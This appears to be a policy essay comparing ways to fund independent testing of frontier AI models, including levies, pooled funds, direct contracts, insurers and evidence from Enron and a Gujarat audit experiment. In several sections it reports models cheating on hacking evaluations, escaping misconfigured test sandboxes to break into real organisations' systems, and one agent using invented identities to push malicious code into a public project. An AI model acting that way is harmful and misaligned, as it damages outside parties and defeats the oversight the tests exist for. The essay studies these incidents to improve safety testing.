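Opponents of industry fees argue that a regulator comes to see the payers as customers. The FDA's drug fees give them a strong example. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates with the industry over what the money will pay for. These negotiations give companies a regular chance to influence how reviewers work, even though they cannot choose their reviewer.

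This could be worse in AI because there are so few frontier developers. In the example above, A and B together pay more than 90% of the levy under most formulas. If B went bankrupt, or if a rival bought it and cut its research, the regulator would have to raise the other developers' bills or dismiss testers. Officials who knew this might hesitate to block a release that B needed to survive.

A compulsory levy removes part of the danger, since a developer cannot reduce its payment by complaining. A legislature can remove more by keeping the levy separate from any promise about service. Developers would pay because the law required it, as listed companies pay the PCAOB, and would get no negotiated deadlines in return. Public money could cover a fixed part of the budget, as Stein and colleagues suggest, and a reserve worth a year's spending would reduce the effect of losing a large payer. But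 losing a developer will remain a concern in a country with only two or three large ones, however it collects the money.

### Political control and slow purchasing

A levy protects testing from the influence of the companies that pay it better than from the influence of the government. Congress decides whether the FDA can collect and spend its fees. During the government shutdown that began in October 2025, the agency could not accept new drug applications that required a fee, even though companies were ready to pay. The PCAOB does not need an annual vote in Congress, but the SEC must approve its budget. An administration hostile to AI testing could withhold money from a levy-funded agency through either route, and one hostile to a particular company could order repeated tests of that company's models.

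The remedy is a more detailed statute. It could set the levy formula and a minimum budget, let the agency spend the money without a yearly vote, and require it to publish why it tested each model and who did the testing. Each of these rules makes interference harder but also weakens the legislature's control over a powerful agency. That tradeoff seems worthwhile for routine tests, where predictability matters most. It is harder to defend for decisions to block a release, which a court or an elected official should be able to review.

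Government purchasing is slow as well. Public bodies usually have to advertise large contracts, compare bids and allow losing bidders to appeal, which can take months. A regulator that started looking for a tester when a model arrived would often hire one only after the launch.

Private funding can be slow too, as the AI Safety Fund's ten-month wait for grants showed. A regulator could keep testers on standing contracts or employ them directly. It could run one open competition every three years, approve several testers for each type of risk, and assign them at a few days' notice. It would still struggle to match private salaries or to bring in a specialist nobody had expected to need, though a small budget outside the standing contracts would help.

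### What smaller developers would pay

Large companies can absorb a fixed charge more easily than small ones, so a badly designed levy could protect the leading developers from competition. Equal shares would be the worst choice. In the example above, they take 1.7% of Company C's revenue and less than 0.01% of Company A's.

A revenue threshold exempts most small companies. New York's \$500 million threshold exempts nearly every startup, and the FDA can waive the application fee for a small company's first drug. But a company that grows from \$499 million to \$501 million in revenue suddenly owes a full share. Basing the levy on AI revenue above the threshold would avoid this jump. The company with \$501 million would pay on \$1 million, and its bill would rise gradually as its revenue grew.

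A small company with a very capable model is a harder problem, because it could owe little or nothing under any revenue-based formula while its model might need as much testing as Company A's. A levy can handle this better than direct payment, because the regulator can test the model with money from the larger developers. But the law has to use capability to decide which models need testing, whatever it uses to decide who pays. The RAISE Act partly separates these decisions, since a frontier developer below the revenue line does not pay the assessment but still has to report serious incidents.

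## The case for keeping funding separate

Under a levy or a common fund, testers do not depend on any single developer, but they all depend on the same administrator. If a group of developers or a hostile government gained influence over that administrator, it would gain influence over every test the administrator paid for. With separate funding, developers would hire testers directly, under strict rules on conflicts of interest, while foundations, governments and perhaps insurers would pay for other tests.

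### Many testers with different backers

If three organisations with different backers find the same danger, anyone who wants to suppress the finding has to persuade all three. Brundage and colleagues favour a large and varied pool of auditors partly for this reason and partly because it encourages new methods. A fund that approves testing methods, as the AI Assessment Fund would, could spread one mistaken method across the industry. Separate contracts also help protect secrets, since developers that share an auditor may worry that it will carry information from one company to another.

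Separate funding can work better than a pooled fund when several independent testers check for the same danger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tester paid by the developer it examines has a 30% chance of softening a serious finding. A pooled fund has only a 10% chance of being captured, but if it is, all its testers soften their findings. With one tester per danger, the pooled fund is safer. With two separately funded, independent testers, the chance that both soften the finding is 9%, about the same as for the fund. With three, it is 2.7%, well below the fund's 10%.

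The result depends on several testers examining the same danger in the same model, and on their failures being unrelated. Neither condition holds very well today. Testers tend to specialise, so a developer can often settle for one opinion on each subject. The map of funders presented at ICML shows that the money behind outside evaluations is more concentrated than chance would explain. If one foundation supports all three testers in the example, the 2.7% could rise as high as 30%.

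### The White House accord

The United States has kept funding separate, partly because the plan for a common body stalled. Instead, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the event the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

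*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers in the two-page accord. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" then assesses whether the controls are working. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

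The accord asks an outsider to assess a company's controls. A good auditor might test a model for dangerous abilities to see whether the company's own tests had missed something. A less ambitious one could check only that the company had a testing procedure and followed it, and could still say it had done what the accord asked.

The arrangement is voluntary. The deadlines, including 31 December 2026 for hiring an auditor, came from a later meeting between the six companies and a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The board committees are supposed to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, but Stan lists that meeting only as an aim. The accord does not create a common fund, so each company will presumably pay the auditor it hires.

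The accord also leaves the word "independent" undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't say who is qualified to do the assessments or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments and would benefit from a rule requiring them, but the accord does omit both points.

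Supporters of separate funding can fairly say that the accord was quick. It got Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had opposed a common standards body, to accept outside auditors within about three months. But it doesn't provide the main benefit of having many testers. The six companies may hire six different auditors, but if each company has only one, nobody else can contradict that auditor's report.

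### Rules for direct contracts

The most developed rules for direct contracts come from the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, RAND, SecureBio, Transluce and four other organisations founded in December 2025. Its AEF-1 standard prohibits payment that depends on the results and requires testers to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a client. Readers can use these disclosures to judge when to be sceptical, but disclosure does not make the tester less dependent on the client.

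The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter published on 18 September 2026, goes further. It concerns embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a developer with much the same access as its staff. The heads of several developers had just endorsed the idea. More than 100 people signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

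Under the letter's conditions, a developer may not own or govern its evaluator, have other significant business with it, or tie any reward to the evaluator's findings. The letter says each developer should embed several organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do similar work, and be able to speak directly to the board. The developer could remove sensitive material from a report, but only for a limited time and for listed reasons such as security, privacy and trade secrets. OpenAI's published contract terms give it a general right to approve publication, which this condition would rule out.

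Many of the signatories run or work for specialist testers, which would gain business if developers could not hire large consulting firms. However, their conditions are close to what other professions require. The ban on other business with the developer, for example, addresses a weakness that helped bring down the energy company Enron. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned \$25 million from auditing Enron and \$27 million from consulting for it, so it was checking work it had helped design. An AI auditor that had advised a developer on its safety controls would be in the same position.

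Individual auditors can have conflicts of interest, as audit firms can. Other industries impose cooling-off periods, during which someone who leaves a company may not audit it, and the same rule can apply to an auditor who wants to join a client. In AI, a long cooling-off period would exclude many people who know how frontier models work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical question while someone else leads the audit. The leader should own no shares in the company, and everyone else involved should disclose any they hold. The official leader could become a front for a subcontractor who leads the audit in practice. Requiring the leader to sign the findings might help, as it has in financial auditing.

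The letter also calls for evaluators to have "funding mechanisms that give them confidence they will remain funded" after an unflattering report. A direct contract can hardly provide that confidence. Even if a developer paid several years' fees in advance and gave up its right to cancel, the evaluator would know that the contract would eventually come up for renewal.

### Anthropic hires Accenture

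On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, checking their alignment and testing their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least \$1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic's share would average at least \$200 million a year, roughly 17 times what the AI Safety Fund has raised in total. One developer thus plans to invest far more than the industry has ever pooled, although the money is an expected investment in capacity rather than a budget for tests.

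The partnership seems to break the letter's rule on other business. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture, the evaluator, pays Anthropic for this tool, whereas Enron paid its auditor for consulting, so Anthropic cannot threaten to take its business elsewhere. But Accenture also earns money by helping other companies adopt AI. A report that Claude was unsafe could embarrass Accenture in front of clients to whom it had recommended Claude, and make its own staff's main programming tool look like a liability.

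One difficulty for opponents of pooling is that Anthropic, the developer with the largest direct contract, has said it would prefer pooled or government funding. It will pay Accenture itself because neither exists yet. It also acknowledges that nobody has set standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

### Why income caps are hard to meet

Another protection is to cap the share of a tester's income that comes from any one client. Under the 10% benchmark from financial auditing, a tester needs at least ten clients paying equal fees, and under the 15% benchmark it needs at least seven. The six companies that signed the White House accord would be too few on their own to meet either benchmark.

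Deeper audits make the problem worse because they cost more. Suppose a developer pays \$5 million a year for a continuous, high-assurance audit of the kind that Brundage and colleagues price at several million dollars. The auditor would need a total annual income of at least \$50 million to stay within a 10% cap, or about \$33 million for a 15% cap. In January 2026, METR had between 21 and 50 employees and Apollo Research had between 15 and 20. Groups of that size would have to grow much larger or turn down the most useful contracts.

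One option is to raise the cap. At 25%, four equal clients would be enough, but a tester would lose a quarter of its income if it offended one. Testers could also find work outside frontier AI. The defence contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI systems for a wide range of clients, and Schellman does cybersecurity assessments. The American accountants' association, AICPA, and the AI insurance startup AIUC have combined a standard security examination with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. Firms like these could accept a frontier developer as a client without depending on it for income, though few have METR's experience with the most capable models.

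The cap on income from one client and the ban on other business with the developer also favour different kinds of tester. A global consulting firm would easily meet the cap, but it probably does other business with every large technology company. A small specialist has no other business with the developer but depends on its fee for much of its income. Arthur Andersen was one of the largest accounting firms in the world, so the cap alone would probably not have stopped it from auditing Enron. A developer that wants to avoid conflicts of interest needs both rules, but few existing organisations could satisfy both and do expert work on frontier models.

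### Philanthropy and the effective altruism charge

Testers can avoid the problem of fees by relying on donations, as METR largely does. A foundation can also pay for research that no developer would commission, or support a tester for years before anyone sees the value of its work.

Critics answer that donors have views of their own. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes attacks on testers, including people at METR, for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many members consider advanced AI extremely dangerous. On this view, METR has a reason to exaggerate risks because alarming findings support its donors' beliefs.

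Some White House officials and AI executives make almost the opposite complaint, that established testers are too close to the leading developers. METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who then joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR. Testers and developers reply that the field has always been small and people who have worked on frontier models are often the best at evaluating them.

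None of this shows that METR got a result wrong. A public register of interests should record the family tie, and a cooling-off rule would cover the move from Anthropic. The charge about effective altruism is harder to address with rules because it concerns beliefs. It still matters, because an accurate warning does little good if officials have already decided to ignore its source.

Funding testers from a variety of sources is the best protection against accusations of bias. If a tester funded by philanthropists worried about AI and a defence contractor with no ties to them both find that a model can break into a power company's network, critics of either cannot easily dismiss the result. This variety requires donors other than Coefficient Giving, whose grants support several of the best-known groups, and developers willing to give unreleased models to testers they do not pay.

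### Public money

Taxes can pay for testing without contributions from developers, as they do for the UK AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres work for the government under agreements that restrict outside work, so they don't rely on developers for money. They also have secure buildings and staff experienced in AI and cybersecurity.

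The proposal is meant to fix a weakness in a June 2026 executive order that created a classified test of models' hacking abilities. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. Research centres could assess the models while federal agencies kept the final decision. The extra step would add time and cost, which the federation considers manageable because the Defense Department already has contracts with the centres. But a centre that depends on the department for income may find it as hard to contradict officials as a private tester does to contradict a developer.

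An agency without enough experts also tends to hand work back to the industry. American aviation regulators delegated so much of the work on the 737 MAX that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees acting for the regulator said they felt undue pressure from managers. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Public funding did not protect the inspections, because the people carrying them out still worked for Boeing.

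### Insurers

Insurers have a better financial reason to want accurate results than any other payer, since they lose money on claims if they underestimate a risk and lose customers if they overestimate it. But an insurer cares only about losses it has agreed to cover. Suppose a policy pays out at most \$500 million, and a model has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing a disaster that costs \$100 billion. Testing that halved the chance would be worth \$50 million a year to society but only \$250,000 to the insurer, less than the estimated price of the most basic audit. The insurer would do better to pay for tests that look for smaller and more common failures, such as data leaks and faulty code.

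Many insurers would prefer not to cover AI, and some have asked regulators for permission to exclude it from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly, and to require frontier developers that sell to the government to carry explicit cover for AI risks. These steps would give insurers a reason to start paying for tests. To make insurers care about the worst disasters, governments would also have to insist on much higher coverage limits, which insurers might refuse to offer at a price developers would accept.

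## Whether pooling produces more testing

Supporters expect pooled funding to produce more testing than the same money spent on separate contracts, because developers would no longer each pay for the same groundwork. The size of the gain depends on which costs a tester pays only once and which recur for every model.

Writing the tasks, recruiting experts to check them and building a secure place to run them are mostly one-off costs, but each new model brings further costs for computing power, staff time and analysis. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on two simulated computer networks in 122 runs, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). AISI could reuse the networks for an eighth model but would have to pay for more runs and for people to check what the model did.

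### Six developers and one test suite

Suppose six developers each release four frontier models a year. A suite of tests for one kind of danger, such as hacking, costs \$2 million to build, and testing one model with it costs \$200,000. If each developer pays for its own suite, the six suites cost \$12 million and the 24 tests cost \$4.8 million, a total of \$16.8 million. If they share one suite, the total is \$6.8 million, and the \$10 million saved would pay for 50 more tests.

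The \$2 million figure is invented but plausible. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) expected to give between \$200,000 and \$5 million to each project in a programme on measuring what AI models can do.

The whole \$10 million saving comes from building five fewer suites, so it doesn't change with the number of models released or the cost of each test. It is therefore a smaller share of total spending when tests are expensive. At \$1 million per model, separate testing would cost \$36 million and common testing \$26 million, a saving of 28% instead of 60%.

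The price of testing could well rise. AISI warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). AISI also found models cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, so checking scores takes more work. Better tools may offset some of the cost. AISI has released a free program that stops a test once the result is stable enough, and another that helps people follow what a model did.

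### Why the real saving is smaller

Testers already use the same suites for several developers, but the example assumes that without a pool, each developer would pay for its own. Open Philanthropy notes that the British and American government institutes both used the benchmarks LAB-Bench and Cybench, along with tasks from METR, to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Philanthropists had paid for some of the benchmarks in use by then, so developers were sharing tests without pooling money.

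Governments supply common tests too. Scale AI's partnership with CAISI (recently renamed CAISSI) produced its first benchmark in October, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports. The benchmark, DualChem, is meant to help government agencies judge the risks of using AI models in chemistry.

A common suite also needs adjusting for each model. Developers' systems use different tools and safeguards, so a test that works on one may fail on another for reasons unrelated to the model's abilities. Suppose the adjustments cost \$50,000 per model, and that three testers already serve all six developers, each with its own suite. The table compares this case with the simpler ones.

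| Arrangement | Building suites | Adjusting them | Testing 24 models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six suites, one per developer | \$12 million | None | \$4.8 million | \$16.8 million |
| One common suite, no adjustments | \$2 million | None | \$4.8 million | \$6.8 million |
| Three testers, each reusing its own suite | \$6 million | \$1.2 million | \$4.8 million | \$12 million |
| One common suite, adjusted for each model | \$2 million | \$1.2 million | \$4.8 million | \$8 million |

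The realistic comparison is between the last two rows, and it shows that pooling saves \$4 million, enough for 16 more tests at \$250,000 each. If a single tester already served everyone with one suite, pooling would save nothing on construction.

The saving could grow again, because the example treats \$2 million as an annual cost and models may outgrow a suite in less than a year. Open Philanthropy gave the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Models scored below 2% when it appeared, and by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had reached 25%. AISI reports that the length of the hacking tasks models can finish on their own has been doubling every few months. If testers had to rebuild their suites every six months, the saving over three separate testers would rise from \$4 million to \$8 million a year. Pooling is therefore most useful for tests that models outgrow quickly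 and that are expensive to replace.

### Staff and budgets against the number of releases

Four models per developer per year is a reasonable guess for the leading companies. AISI's publications for 2026 cover five models from Anthropic and OpenAI between spring and late September: Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. They also cover Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download. These eight are a minimum count of the year's frontier releases, since none comes from Google, Meta or xAI.

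The organisations that test frontier AI models differ greatly in size. The staff costs for METR and Apollo Research in the table are estimates based on \$300,000 per employee per year.

| Tester | Staff | Money per year |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million, by its own account |
| CAISI | Fewer than 200 | \$10 million |
| METR | 21 to 50 in January 2026 | \$6 million to \$15 million for staff |
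| Apollo Research | 15 to 20 in January 2026 | \$4.5 million to \$6 million for staff |

AISI is by far the best equipped, with priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models in about two years, or roughly 15 a year, which is fewer than the 24 in the example. Its staff also do a lot of other work, including research on persuasion and on keeping AI systems under human control, so the average doesn't show how many models they could test if they did nothing else.

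Money is a more obvious limit in the United States. CAISI's allocation is about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and would cover only 50 people at \$200,000 each, with nothing left for computing. OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase CAISI's funding. But CAISI has also lost staff, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, and a larger budget would not by itself fix those problems.

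The adjusted common suite costs \$8 million, about a tenth of AISI's budget. Four such programmes, covering hacking, biology, chemistry and deception, would cost \$32 million. The leading developers could easily afford that, but it is less clear whether a fund could spend the money well.

### Limits that funding does not lift

Few people can do this work, and they are in demand everywhere. After Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests last summer, Anthropic hired METR for an eight-week investigation. AISI had its own incident and asked METR to review it. METR also investigated the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Each of these jobs took some of METR's small staff away from testing new models.

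A richer fund could hire specialists, but in its first year or two it would mostly hire them from existing testers. If it hired five biologists from Britain's AISI, the pool could do more testing but AISI could do less. A fund that promised several years of income could train new people, which is a good argument for pooling, though the benefit would come slowly. Brundage and colleagues list increasing the number of auditors quickly without lowering quality among the most urgent challenges for their own proposal.

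Access to models is even harder to buy. In September, reports suggested that AISI would not get to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) says it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph, the Trump administration had asked developers not to share unreleased models with the institute, then changed its mind in October. AISI had the staff, the computers and a guaranteed budget throughout. A pooled fund's testers could also be denied models if a government objected to them.

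When testers do get access, it often starts only days or weeks before the release. Extra money can then pay for more computing power and more people working in parallel, but it can't shorten work such as the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. A fund would get more from such trials by running them on models already on sale and using the results to improve the quick tests it runs before the next launch.

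Some tests also need secret information, such as what intelligence agencies know about attackers or weapons. AISI argued in 2024 that government testers are uniquely able to use such knowledge, and it recruits partly from the British intelligence agencies. Only a government can grant security clearances, though a fund can pay the salaries of people who hold them. Open Philanthropy expected developers' security rules to tighten, which would make it harder for any outsider to examine a model closely.

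### One supplier, three developers

Sharing a tester saves money, but a problem at the tester can affect several developers at once. Irregular, a three-year-old startup, tests the hacking abilities of models for several leading developers. In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached the internet during its tests and broke into outside organisations' systems, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

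OpenAI (2026) explained that, in its case, Irregular had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access but had misconfigured the environment, so they did have access. Irregular had also invented a company for them to attack and accidentally given it the name of a real website. An OpenAI model found the real site, exploited a basic weakness and then used login details it discovered there.

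Irregular paused the evaluations. Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models for about a month, according to The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026). The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) called the affair a story about "a single point of failure". The developers had created this dependence without a pooled fund, by choosing the same supplier. A fund would create the same dependence if it gave all its hacking tests to the cheapest or most experienced tester.

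A second tester would have been little help after 28 July, when AISI discovered that agents in its own hacking exercise had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. One had tried to get malicious code into a public software project, using invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. AISI stopped all related tests and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. Several of its teams worked on the repairs, and AISI could not resume most of its evaluations for about nine weeks, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

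The two failures had different causes, since AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. But both testers had underestimated what the models would do with it, and both had switched off some of the usual safeguards. Separate organisations protect against a shared failure only if they also work differently. The repairs still favour pooling, because a small tester may be unable to afford live monitoring and properly isolated computers, and a fund could pay for a design that every tester could copy.

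### Learning the test and sharing secrets

If developers know that their models will all face the same test suite, their engineers will prepare for it. Even without cheating, they can practise on similar tasks, fix the failures they see and end up with a model that scores well but isn't much safer. Every developer will also pay less attention to weaknesses that the suite doesn't cover.

Keeping some questions secret, as MLCommons does, helps only if developers cannot see them, but OpenAI had access to FrontierMath when it reported o3's score. Open Philanthropy recommends holding back a representative set of questions and measuring how much worse models do on them than on the published ones. A large gap suggests that the public score is no longer reliable. This check matters more with a common suite, because a leaked question would affect the results of all six developers in the example.

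Honest mistakes spread in the same way. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that the task couldn't be solved within the permitted limits. If everyone used the same faulty task, their scores would agree and look reliable.

Developers worry more about their secrets. According to CyberScoop, Irregular held unreleased models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. An employee who works on both could accidentally pass one company's methods to the other. Separate teams would reduce the danger, but a firm of 20 people may have only one expert on a given subject.

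Models can also leave behind material that other models use. During AISI's exercise, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found and used a digital key that another developer's agent had left in public on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Some agents also left instructions for others working on the same task. Such help may make a model seem more capable than it is, so a shared tester has to clean up after each run, including on outside websites, before it tests a competitor's model.

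### When several models arrive together

If a pool has two testing teams and each model occupies one team for four weeks, the pool can test 26 models a year, just enough for the 24 in the example. But developers watch each other and often launch close together. If four models arrive in the same week, two have to wait four weeks for a team. Their developers would have to delay the launch, accept a shorter test or release the models untested.

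With four teams, nobody would wait in that case, but the teams would spend only about 46% of their time on new releases. The fund would also have to pay for the rest of their time, which they could spend writing new tests and re-examining models that have changed since launch. They would have plenty of this work, since Brundage and colleagues warn that a change to a model or the software around it can make an audit's findings misleading within days or weeks.

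A pool also needs a rule for deciding which models to test first. AISI has concentrated on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones. That is a sensible use of scarce experts, and a pool could do the same and run only the common suite on the others. Testing strictly in order of launch date would be simpler, but developers could then book early places for models that weren't ready.

### Several testers within one pool

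Developers can share the expensive groundwork without sharing a single tester. The fund could pay for one common suite, which any approved tester could run, and give three testers \$500,000 each to develop secret tests of their own. One tester would run the common suite on a new model, and another would spend less time on it, using its own methods. If the second examination cost \$100,000, the year's bill would look like this:

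| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| One common suite | \$2 million |
| Three sets of secret tests | \$1.5 million |
| Adjusting the common suite for 24 models | \$1.2 million |
| Running the common suite on 24 models | \$4.8 million |
| A second examination of each model | \$2.4 million |
| Total | \$11.9 million |

That is almost exactly what it would cost three testers with separate suites to examine each model once. The pool could instead examine each model once with a single suite for \$8 million, but the second examination is worth the extra \$3.9 million because it gives developers a reason to prepare for more than the common suite and can catch a faulty task or a careless tester.

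The two testers should use separate computer systems, so that a security failure at one does not stop the other. Each should have enough spare staff to take over urgent work, and the fund should rehearse the handover. Testers would also have to tell each other about accidents quickly. The company Irregular plans to publish what it has learned about containing models, and a fund could make such reports a condition of payment.

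Specialists don't each need to run a complete testing programme. Brundage and colleagues suggest consortia and subcontracts for audits that need more expertise than one organisation has. A tester that is good at hacking could lead an audit and hire a few chemists for one part of it. The same chemists could work for several testers, though some testers would have to wait if they all needed the chemists in the same week.

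Someone also has to check the quality of the testing. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of auditors' work. A pool could set aside part of its budget for this and give it to an organisation that does none of the pool's testing. AISI's request to METR is an early version of this idea, and it also shows the difficulty, because checking another tester takes time that METR could otherwise spend testing models.

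## Whether pooled money makes testers independent

Supporters of pooling argue that a tester paid by a common fund can criticise one developer without losing a client. Evidence from accounting, pollution control, credit ratings and medical research partly supports them, but suggests that changing who pays helps mainly when someone neutral also chooses the examiner and checks the work.

### Enron's hold over its auditor

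Arthur Andersen approved accounts in which Enron hid large debts from investors. According to Tech Policy Press, Andersen saw signs of fraud but ignored them because it did not want to upset a valuable client. Enron collapsed in 2001, and thousands of people lost their jobs and pensions.

Internal documents that congressional investigators released in 2002 show how the pressure worked. In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They knew its accounting was aggressive but thought its fees could reach \$100 million a year, and they kept it. The next month, Andersen took Carl Bass off Enron matters after Enron complained about him. Bass was an Andersen expert who had objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron could exert this pressure without bribing anyone because it could always hire another auditor.

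A common fund would have removed that threat, but Enron could still have paid Andersen for consulting unless the fund's rules forbade it. A single scandal can't show how often direct payment distorts audits or how much a different arrangement would help, but an experiment in India measured both.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the factory chooses and pays. To prevent abuse, the state barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, required their teams to get a new certificate every two years, and let the regulator disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

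Regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (\$480) for an audit, although a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

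The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to study all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly selected 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid every auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.

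In the second year, the researchers added a bonus for accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' received 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter received 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed the same. Towards the end of that year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system, so the two systems could be compared directly.

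| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The first two rows show how auditors protected their clients. They usually put the reading between 75% and 100% of the limit, where it was unlikely to attract attention. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, while the colleges found that 59% did.

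The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. It probably didn't do this by recruiting more honest firms, because 15 audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and those same firms reported more violations at plants that had not hired them. A tester's good reputation may therefore be a poor guide to how it would behave if its clients had more or less power over it.

The plants also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, or roughly a fifth of the typical variation in readings. A few extreme readings account for part of this reduction, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

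Almost all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain why. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate audits reduced pollution where a bad result was likely to bring a severe penalty. A voluntary fund for AI testing could not close anyone down, so its main penalty would be publishing the result.

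### What the experiment leaves open

The researchers introduced the changes together because they had too few plants to test each one separately, so the study does not show how much pooled payment achieved by itself. Auditors reported sharply more pollution when the bonus began, which is some evidence that it helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depended on the others. If plants could still choose their auditors, they would look for lenient ones even if a pool paid them. Auditors who received higher fees but faced no checks could simply keep the extra money. Checks alone would be weak, because a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor get hired again. The old system's three-year limit supports this reasoning, since a plant that had to change auditors could choose another lenient one. Rotation in an AI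 testing fund would have the same weakness if developers chose the replacements.

The pool in Gujarat also differed from one that AI companies would set up because the researchers raised the money themselves. The auditors therefore had no reason to fear that angry factory owners would cut the next year's budget. This means the experiment supports a pool with neutral funding more strongly than one that depends on money from the companies being tested.

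Repeat checks would be affordable in AI. In the earlier example of six developers, repeating a fifth of the year's tests would cost about \$1 million. Disagreements between testers would be harder to interpret, though. The colleges could measure the same chimney with the same equipment, so a large disagreement was a good sign that the auditor was wrong. With an AI model, a second tester might get a different result because it found a better way to bring out a dangerous ability. A bonus for matching scores would penalize that tester for its skill, so it would be better to reward testers for findings that someone else can reproduce.

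### Who should choose a credit rater?

Credit rating agencies face similar pressure in a market with far more money at stake. A company that sells bonds usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay them, and investors rely on the rating.

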